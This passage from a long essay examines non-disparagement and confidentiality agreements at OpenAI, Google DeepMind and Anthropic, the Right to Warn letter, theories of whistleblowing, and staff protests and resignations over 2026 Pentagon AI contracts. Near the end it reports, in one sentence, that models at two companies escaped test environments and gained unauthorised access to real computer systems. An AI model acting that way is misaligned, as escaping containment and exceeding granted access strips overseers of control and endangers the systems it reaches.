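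The executive's promise makes a lawsuit less likely but doesn't rule one out. Staff told the Post that such assurances still leave them uncertain about what they can say. The executive might leave, or later managers might make an exception for a critic who did serious damage. A British court might hold Google to the promise, but a former employee could confirm this only through an expensive lawsuit. Some people also feel bound by what they signed even if nobody will enforce it, as did the former OpenAI employee at METR who wanted a reputation for keeping agreements.

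Current employees have more reason to worry because the promise does not cover them, and Google can punish them without going to court, for instance by dismissing them or denying them a promotion. The two workers who spoke to the Post stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

Google could easily remove most of this uncertainty. The ban benefits only Google, so the company could waive it by sending each employee a signed letter. OpenAI did something similar by email for hundreds of former staff. Google may want to keep the clause as a defence against a malicious critic, or it may not want to be seen giving in to a protest. Either way, staff can reasonably doubt the promise while Google refuses to write it into their contracts.

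Liguori thinks employees overestimate the danger. She told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and encouraged others to speak too. There is no sign so far that Google has taken action against her, which supports her view. But she was already in the news when she broke the clause, and a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to her criticism and to the clause. An engineer with a less newsworthy complaint would not have that protection.

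### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic mostly used non-disparagement clauses when employees left. The practice became public in mid-2024, soon after the OpenAI scandal, when a LessWrong user alleged that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the United States.

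He added that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, so employees who refused to sign a severance agreement would normally have lost only the severance pay. Anthropic's employment contracts outside the United States were more like DeepMind's, because employees accepted the terms when they were hired.

McCandlish wrote that the routine use of such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. OpenAI had sent its notices to former staff nine days before that date, so the scandal there probably led Anthropic to review its own agreements.

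Anthropic told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, even if a confidentiality clause had forbidden it, and that it would not enforce the old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. This was narrower than a full release, because it did not clearly cover former employees who wanted to criticise Anthropic on other subjects, such as its treatment of staff. It was more generous than OpenAI's offer in its treatment of mutual agreements. OpenAI did not release people who had signed these, whereas McCandlish said that Anthropic would keep its own side of such agreements while leaving the signers free to talk about them.

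He also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. The researcher Neel Nanda, who had worked for Anthropic as a consultant, quoted an agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that was clear on this point. It required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential, along with the circumstances in which his engagement ended. It still allowed him to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law, report crimes to the police and report regulatory breaches to a regulator. Anthropic also granted two further exceptions to the secrecy clause that Nanda had asked for.

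Those exceptions would have let him report a broken rule to the authorities, but not normally warn a friend with a job offer from Anthropic that the company asked people who left not to criticise it. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep severance terms secret, since an employee who learns what a colleague received may demand the same. But Anthropic could have kept the amount secret without hiding the ban on criticism.

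In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. The company can still offer such clauses. Like Google's assurance, the commitment is a company policy that later managers could change, but because Anthropic published it, outsiders could at least notice a change.

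The table compares the terms at the three companies.

| Agreement | Stage | Duration | Price of refusing | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, exit agreement | Departure | Life | Vested equity, or access to tender offers | OpenAI dropped the clause in May 2024 and released most signers |
| Google DeepMind, older British contracts | Hiring | Life | The job | The clause remains, but Google says it will not enforce it against people who have left |
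| Google DeepMind, new contracts | Hiring | Apparently until the employee leaves | The job | In use |
| Anthropic, severance agreements | Departure | Not public | Severance pay | Anthropic began removing the terms in June 2024 and says it will not enforce old ones against safety concerns |
| Anthropic, some contracts outside the United States | Hiring | Not public | The job | As for its severance agreements |

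## Why some refuse and most sign, and the case for confidentiality

Daniel Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign its exit agreement because he did not think the policy was ethical. He explained why in a public statement on 4 June 2024, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #8* reproduces in full. He wrote that there was a lot researchers still did not understand about how advanced AI systems work, that the technology had little or no oversight, and that profit pushed the companies to move fast. He argued that employees were therefore "some of the only people in a position to warn the public", and that making them afraid to speak was dangerous.

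thezvi credits him with taking his stand without revealing anything confidential. Kokotajlo also thought that employees owed something to the public, who would "bear the brunt of these dangers".

Most contracts chiefly affect the people who sign them. But when a company pays a former employee never to criticise it, the public loses a possible warning without having any say, even if both parties are content. This is a reason not to sell one's silence even at a fair price. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down an agreement of this kind worth close to a million dollars.

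Biddle contrasts Sofia Liguori's objection to Google's current military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Liguori told Breese that she "felt so hypocritical" when her team talked about its good works and never mentioned Project Nimbus. Alex Turner, who also left DeepMind over military work, thought the Pentagon deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala. Both wanted to change something they thought was wrong and to stop being part of it.

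A further reason is that whistleblower statutes mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law. An employee who revealed this would breach an NDA and might have no statute to rely on. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees free of charge, made the same point in 2024.

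### The Right to Warn letter

On the day of his statement, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the leading AI companies. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the group formed out of conversations that began when he wrote about his departure on LessWrong.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

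Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he did not want the letter to be only about OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that nobody outside knows, and have strong financial reasons not to share it. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

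1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff take their concerns to the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
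4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, who signed as a former OpenAI employee, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principle banning anti-criticism agreements covers only public facts and personal opinions. He says the principle calling for an anonymous channel covers confidential information, which its recipients would have to keep confidential.

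The principle on open criticism would allow staff to publish some confidential information, but not trade secrets. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who disclosed this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but would still breach a typical NDA.

The last principle is the most controversial and could cover any confidential information. In Saunders's example, an employee called Eve reports a concern through an anonymous channel that promises an answer within 30 days. No answer comes, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little as she can. Saunders does not think the principle should protect her if she ignores the channel and posts a rant that includes intellectual property. But the letter also claimed a right to go straight to the public while a company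 had no adequate channel, and it did not say who would judge whether a channel was adequate.

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles. Its spokesperson told Android Authority (2024) that the company was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI had also created an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said in an online exchange that her company also had an anonymous hotline, for concerns about compliance with its safety policy. A company hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, which was for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. Four months later, Anthropic promised to let people raise safety concerns despite any non-disparagement clause, which came close to the first principle, on criticism.

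### Why most people sign

OpenAI's departing staff had obvious reasons to sign, since they stood to lose equity they had already earned and some had a week to decide. But Beth Barnes, the METR researcher who had signed OpenAI's agreement, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI had never affected her decisions either.

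People may also want the money for good causes. Barnes made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI equity. One commenter on the post suggested that a person might reasonably sign to fund AI safety research. Another doubted that many people were doing this, since he knew of important projects that still had no funding. He also thought integrity mattered more than the money.

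The first commenter is right that someone who expects never to criticise OpenAI, and who would give away a million dollars, may well do more good by signing. But people must decide whether to sign before they know what they will want to say, as Kokotajlo had to.

Many people do not want to criticise a former employer. Jacob Hilton, who had signed the agreement himself, thought this was true of most of his former colleagues, and that most people also avoid attaching their names to a controversy. Someone who does not want to criticise the company, or is still fond of the people there, gives up very little by signing.

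Critics of AI companies can also lose goodwill and future work without breaking any contract. Barnes thought the biggest pressures against criticising the companies on safety were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. By informal power she meant anything from showing a little less enthusiasm for joint research to making life harder for a critic's friends who still work at the company. AI safety is a small field, and evaluators like METR need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

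Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, blamed the agreements more. OpenAI's employees had said very little about the reasons for the board's dispute with Sam Altman in November 2023, and Ladish had thought this was mostly because of social pressure. After the exit agreements became public, he concluded that the agreements had been an even bigger factor. Barnes had first-hand knowledge, but people who read the clause more literally than she did would have felt more constrained.

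Current employees also have reason to be tactful if they believe they can do more good inside the company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes a version of this belief. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He said that people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. An employee who believes this will want to stay and keep the trust of decision-makers.

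Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". That belief may be true, but it is convenient for people with very well-paid jobs, and they cannot know what would have happened if they had left. Askell has described colleagues asking for her ethical concerns before a launch, even though she might delay the launch.

Employees who stay can sometimes speak out too. After Coxon resigned, two of Anthropic's current safety leads publicly agreed with some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. They were describing a problem across the industry, including at their own company, which was probably safer than accusing a particular executive of negligence.

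### What outsiders can learn from silence

The Right to Warn letter disappointed some readers because it contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, a claim Microsoft denied at the time. Readers could not tell whether the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more or whether they had little more to say.

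An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Ten people leave an AI company. Before hearing from them, an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company has serious safety failings. If it does, each person who is free to criticise it has a 20 percent chance of speaking up. If it does not, each still has a 2 percent chance of doing so, perhaps because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. Each person decides independently.

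Suppose all ten are free to speak and none does. The probability of this is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, if the company has serious failings, and 0.98^10, or about 0.817, if it doesn't. The outsider began by thinking the two cases equally likely, so the silence lowers the probability of serious failings from 50 percent to 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.817), or about 12 percent.

Now suppose non-disparagement clauses bind eight of them. Those eight would be silent in either case, so only the silence of the other two is evidence.

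| Leavers free to speak | Chance that all stay silent if there are failings | Chance that all stay silent if there are none | Probability of failings after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.817 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.960 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An outsider who knows about the clauses will lower the probability of serious failings only to 40 percent. But OpenAI's agreement was secret, and an outsider who wrongly assumes that all ten people are free to speak will lower it to 12 percent. The ban on criticism makes silence weaker evidence that the company is sound, and people who don't know about the ban will give that silence too much weight. The public is also less likely to get a warning. If the company does have serious failings, the chance that at least one person speaks up is 89 percent when all ten are free to do so and 36 percent when only two are.

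*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to correct the outsider's mistake. It borrows from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If an order arrives, the company takes the statement down, and attentive readers can guess why. The post invited former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, and their answers went into a spreadsheet. As more people declared themselves free, the silence of the others would become more noticeable. In the example, if two people declared themselves free and eight stayed silent, that would suggest the company's good reputation was based on very little evidence.

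One commenter thought a private contract might get around canaries by requiring signers to say they are free of any such agreement. Warrant canaries work partly because the American government has much less power to make people speak than to forbid it. The commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, but thought a company could write future agreements with canaries in mind.

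A more serious weakness is that people who have been released may not bother to say so. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, said in the discussion that OpenAI had released around half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with, and that she was not surprised most people had made no public statement. A missing canary is therefore only weak evidence that someone is still bound.

Even when people are definitely free to speak, their silence is weak evidence about the company if informal pressure and a preference for neutrality keep most of them quiet. Suppose each person's chance of speaking up is only 0.05 when there are serious failings and 0.005 when there are not. If all ten people are free and silent, the probability of failings falls only to about 39 percent, almost the same as when clauses bound eight of the more talkative group. Removing the clauses would not help outsiders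 much unless people also felt able to speak.

The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff who went on to evaluate AI models or work on policy, some of them at government institutes. Hilton replied that people in such jobs usually avoid disparaging companies anyway, so they don't seem partisan, and he doubted that the agreement had constrained their official work much. He may be right, but outsiders have no good way of checking. When an evaluator says something bland about OpenAI, it could be an honest judgement or the effect of a contract. Another commenter pointed out that even if an evaluator truthfully swore that the agreement had never influenced her, she could not expect reasonable people to rely on her word. The clause therefore damages the credibility of honest evaluators who have nothing bad to say.

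### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most employers. The weights of a frontier model are files that may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals to help with crimes, and the company can't get the copy back. Bommasani and colleagues list controls on insiders among the defences a developer needs, and a company can hardly maintain those controls if its staff are free to decide what to take home.

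Technical knowledge can be dangerous even without the weights. A researcher might want to warn the public that a model gives useful help with biological weapons. If she includes the prompts that worked, she also tells criminals how to get that help. The model's developer may be able to fix the flaw quickly, but the same tricks often work on other companies' models, and those companies may not be able to fix theirs as fast.

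Keeping trade secrets matters for safety as well as profit. A careful company that discovers a much cheaper way to train models may have good reason to fear what a careless competitor would do with it. People who think AI progress is too fast should be especially reluctant to see training methods leak. Confidentiality also protects privacy, because the company's records include customers' conversations with its chatbot and things employees told each other in confidence.

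Joshua Achiam of OpenAI defended confidentiality in his reply to the Right to Warn letter, which thezvi quotes at length. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information on their own judgement. He wrote that staff at AI companies could already talk publicly about the risk of disaster, and that their leaders supported this even though they found it awkward. In return, staff were not to share confidential information. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers reserved the right to break that understanding.

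This is a strong argument, because safety researchers are most useful when colleagues tell them about problems early. An engineer who finds a fault needs to be able to write "I think this model is unsafe to release" without worrying that a newspaper will print it. If people fear leaks, they may raise fewer concerns, or raise them only in conversation. Managers would then learn less, and anyone investigating later would find fewer documents.

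Askell disagreed with Achiam's prediction. In her experience, colleagues who knew she might object still brought her into discussions about launches because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections raised inside the company. Her colleagues might have been less willing to include her if they had expected her to take their discussions to a reporter.

thezvi accepted the letter's first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. He preferred an honour system, in which people keep confidences except in extreme cases, and then break the rules and take the consequences. That would discourage frivolous leaks. It would also mean that the public got its most important warnings only from people brave or rich enough to bear the punishment. He did think that companies should at least not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm.

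Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the fourth principle as a way to make companies build channels that work. If a company's secrets might end up in the press, it has a reason to answer Eve within 30 days. Without that risk, it could ignore her and she would have nowhere else to go.

Companies often don't have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues think the AI industry could be much more open with little or no harm to security or competition. A company can publish general facts about a risk while privately warning other developers about the specific flaw. It loses almost nothing by publishing what its competitors already know. It can show more sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure, or give outside evaluators controlled access.

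Most of these reasons support an NDA but not a non-disparagement clause. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing its weights, training methods, instructions for making a weapon or anybody's private messages. Achiam himself said that a narrower proposal, protecting discussion of risk without confidential material, would have been enough. Similarly, one commenter on the canary post would support contracts that stop people from spreading insights about how to make AI more capable, but not contracts that stop them from criticising AI companies.

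Companies have a fair complaint about critics who used to work for them. If a former employee calls the company reckless, people will take her seriously, and the company may be unable to defend itself without publishing documents it needs to protect. A promise not to disparage can also help end a bitter dispute, particularly if both sides make it. But these reasons justify at most a limited, freely negotiated promise with an exception for safety, not a lifelong ban on criticism in every employee's contract or a rule against revealing that the ban exists.

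### When speaking out is allowed, and when it is a duty

Philosophers disagree about when an employee may or must reveal an organisation's secrets. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists for engineering students. He held that an employee may go public if her organisation's product or policy will do "serious and considerable harm to the public". She must first have told her superior, concluded that the superior would do nothing effective, and tried the organisation's other procedures as far as was reasonable.

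Going public becomes a duty only if she also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the threat is real, and good reason to think that revealing it will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

None of these conditions requires the danger to be illegal, so De George's approach covers legal dangers that many statutes leave out. Some of the AI refusers also have little trouble meeting the condition about trying internally first. Kokotajlo urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Turner and Liguori had also tried persuasion first.

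Uncertainty is harder to deal with. De George wrote about a product that *will* do harm, and few AI researchers are sure that AI will. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. It makes more sense to count a serious risk as a kind of harm than to read De George's condition literally, which would exclude any danger that will probably never happen. Nobody would want an engineer to keep quiet about an airliner with a 5 percent chance of crashing on its next flight, and a 5 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to about 400 million expected deaths.

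But the airline engineer could point to tests and crash records, while the 5 percent figure is the typical answer from a wide range of guesses. If a guess about an enormous harm were enough to justify a leak, almost any leak would be permissible. De George's demand for convincing evidence is useful here, even though he made it a condition only of the duty to blow the whistle. A researcher who knows that her company skipped a test required by its own safety policy may have an email that proves it, but one who fears that superhuman AI will kill everyone has no document that would convince an impartial observer.

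The condition about preventing harm is also difficult to meet. If one company delays a model after a disclosure, its competitors may carry on. A disclosure might still lead to new laws for the whole industry, but few employees could honestly call this probable. De George's conditions would therefore permit an employee to reveal a well-documented danger more often than they would oblige her to.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that the standard theory of whistleblowing did not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and later testified to the commission that investigated its destruction. The crew were already dead when he testified, so he could not have been trying to prevent their deaths.

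Davis argued instead that the duty comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage quoted by Oxford University Press. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. The duty applies only if she is right about the wrongdoing and her part in it, and has good grounds for believing both.

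Davis's theory also applies to legal conduct, because it concerns moral wrongdoing. If exposing the public to a risk without their consent is already a serious wrong, an employee would have a duty to speak even if no disaster followed. She would not have to show that a disaster was likely or that she could prevent it. The more people the company endangered, the more serious the wrong would be.

But AI researchers disagree about whether it is wrong. Coxon thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are gambling with people's lives. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger can still see no wrongdoing if they believe that a careful company makes disaster less likely. Davis's theory implies that the two should act in opposite ways, and it does not help them decide who is right.

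Davis's theory also takes into account what job an employee did, which De George's conditions do not. Coxon researched how to train models, and a company can keep using such methods after the researcher leaves, so resigning may not end his contribution. A security engineer who spent the same years protecting the model weights from theft contributed less to the danger, if at all. Liguori's project concerned the electricity grid, but her case still fits the theory well because she believed the project helped make the company's military work look respectable.

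*Silence as complicity and action as silence* extends complicity to people whose work contributes nothing to the wrongdoing. In its example, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students becomes complicit by failing to report it. An AI safety researcher who knew that managers had hidden a failed test might be complicit in the same way, although she had no part in hiding it.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, offers a test that may suit uncertain dangers better. She argues that an unauthorised disclosure of state secrets can be justified if it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An AI company's secrets are different, since no elected government decided to keep them. But whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits does seem to be a question for public deliberation,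 and people can't discuss it properly without knowing roughly what the companies know. They would not need the weights or the training methods.

All of these theories can conflict with a promise the employee has already made. The Ethics Centre points out that a justified breach of confidentiality still leaves a "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make amends. Employees can hardly avoid this risk with an NDA, because they could not do the work without one, and it protects things worth protecting. A non-disparagement clause creates the same conflict with much less justification. It bars employees from criticising the company, and when they sign it they cannot know whether they will one day have a duty to do so.

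## Refusing the work: petitions, resignations and union demands

An employee who objects to the work itself can petition the company to drop a project, resign, or join colleagues in refusing to do it. A company can ignore all of these unless it fears losing staff, customers or its reputation. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested, but in 2026 it signed a broader one despite another protest.

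### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage and help find targets. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and several resigned. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google's leaders at first defended the contract but then chose not to renew it. They also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and the company was wary of defence work for years.

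The petition was persuasive partly because Google had reason to believe that more people would leave. Its engineers could easily find other jobs, and some had already left. Google could also drop Maven, a separate project, without changing anything it sold to other customers.

The 2026 dispute began at Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months.

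In February, at the height of that quarrel, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse what Anthropic had refused. Several hundred people had signed by the end of the month, most of them at Google, and the number kept rising in early March. The signatories were right that each company has a reason to give in if it expects its rivals to. But their letter could not make either company trust the other, and OpenAI soon signed its own deal with the Pentagon, as did Elon Musk's xAI.

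In April, news leaked that Google was about to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google signed the contract anyway. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. The Maven petition had thousands, when Google's parent company had about half as many employees as it does now.

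The contract does mention the protesters' two main fears. It states that Google does not intend its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, and that the technology "should not" serve either purpose. Experts told Nolan that these words place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

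The phrase "any lawful purpose" is also broader than it sounds. Legal experts say the government may still buy personal data from commercial brokers, even though several American laws seem to forbid mass surveillance of citizens. It could then use AI to combine the data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

### Why Google's staff had less leverage in 2026

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, blamed the job market and Google's limits on internal communication. She said layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace, and employers hoped AI would replace some of them. She also said Google had learned from Maven to limit how staff communicated, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon contract, or even the letter, because Google never clearly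 told staff it was negotiating.

Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired more than 50 people after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. The company accused them of disrupting their colleagues' work. Signing a letter is much milder than occupying an office, but an employee deciding whether to sign in 2026 could hardly be sure how much protest Google would tolerate.

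Refusing the contract would also have achieved less. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could get AI elsewhere. Anthropic's treatment showed that a company might be punished severely for refusing. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply-chain label in September 2026.

The change in the technology will probably last longest. An engineer could decline to work on Maven and still do other work at Google. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, and the version that helps a student with homework may also help a military planner. "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways," the DeepMind researcher told Nolan. To avoid contributing, this researcher would have to stop improving Gemini altogether.

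### The case for the contracts

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military. It could also argue that rejecting the Pentagon's terms would bring legal and business risks, as it had for Anthropic.

Sam Altman made a more principled argument to OpenAI's employees in March. According to a partial transcript that CNBC obtained and Techdirt quotes, he said they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Elected leaders, unlike a company's engineers, answer to voters for how the armed forces are used. Few people would want a supplier's staff to be able to shut down a military system during a war because they disliked the war.

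This is a good reason not to let employees approve individual operations. But the Google letter opposed a contract before the company had signed it, and democracy does not oblige a company to sell whatever the government asks for. The appeal to the law is also weaker for AI than for older technology, because legislators have not yet decided on some of the uses that worry the staff.

OpenAI made more concessions than Google. Its deal provoked dissent among employees and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but at least one senior employee still resigned. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and he found no such guarantee in Google's. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's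 contract might undermine the guarantee.

| Contract | Protest by staff | Pressure from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Thousands of signatures, several resignations | Wide press coverage | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI, Pentagon deal (2026) | Open dissent, and a senior resignation after the apology | Customer boycott and heavy criticism | Altman apologised and promised to renegotiate parts |
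| Google, Pentagon deal (2026) | About 1,000 signatures, public criticism by a few employees | Less scrutiny than OpenAI received | Google kept the contract |

Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit what happened with OpenAI's exit agreements, where the company backed down mainly because of publicity. Google signed its deal after OpenAI had taken most of the criticism. The DeepMind researcher suspected that the company was counting on people having moved on and accepted such deals as "the new normal".

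### Resigning over the deals

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation, though she did not object to military AI in general. A few days before she announced her departure, Altman had come close to conceding the lack of deliberation when he called the deal sloppy and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Her public resignation came too late to cause those concessions, but it kept up the pressure on OpenAI.

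Alex Turner describes his attempt to change Google's mind in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. His attempt began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security agents shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner was disturbed to learn that Google sold cloud services to parts of the department. When the Pentagon began to pressure Anthropic, he expected Google to face the same demands and give in.

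Turner wrote a 25-page counteroffer for Google to put to the Pentagon, with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used Google's models. Experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to send it to two senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, at 11:45 p.m., Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

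Turner had also tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had more leverage than a petition. Dean was Google's 30th employee and helps lead the Gemini project, and Turner believed the company could not do without him. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Dean to fight for restrictions, according to a summary on Turner's blog, turntrout. Dean had publicly opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. At Turner's request, he also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, against his employer's position. Over lunch, Turner hoped Dean would go further and threaten to resign if Google accepted the deal.

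Turner guesses that Dean never made this threat. If Dean had, Turner would have expected Google to win at least some binding terms. But Turner cannot know what Dean told Google's leaders in private. Dean may have argued hard and lost, or may have thought that a threat would fail and leave him without influence over later decisions.

Turner's main complaint concerns a public pledge that Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind as a company signed in 2018, promising not to help anyone build or use lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that people who signed and stayed should explain how the Pentagon deal is consistent with the pledge or say that they no longer hold it, and that they should resign if they do neither.

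A signatory could give the explanation he asks for. The contract is not for autonomous weapons. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said today's language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, but feared the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems. Google can't veto how the Pentagon uses its models, so a signatory could promise only that Google does not intend to support autonomous weapons.

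Turner answers colleagues who stay in order to steer Google by asking, "What steering?" He argues that if they could not win one binding term on an issue this clear, they are unlikely to win one later. He also thinks that people who stay after a company crosses their red line show the company that it can safely cross the next one. Both points have force, especially against someone who has promised themselves to leave "if things get bad enough" but never decided what would count.

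Still, a single failure does not show that insiders have no influence. Their successes often go unnoticed because nobody reports on a clause that a company quietly dropped, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Turner's own exit on 9 June, about six weeks after the deal, did not change the contract either. He concludes that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He had not joined another AI company, and wrote that he was unemployed.

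### Jacob Coxon's warning

Unlike Turner, who objected to a particular contract, Jacob Coxon objected to building more powerful AI at all under present conditions. Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and makes itself more capable.

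The series reached far more people than earlier resignations had. A day after the announcement, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, counted more than 115 million views of it, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put them at 169 million by 13 September. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

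In paddo's view, the posts spread because people still working at the companies agreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

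Their support surely helped, but the public was also unusually ready to listen. That summer, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies had announced that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon thought the moment was "ripe for this sort of chat".

#### What he was free to say

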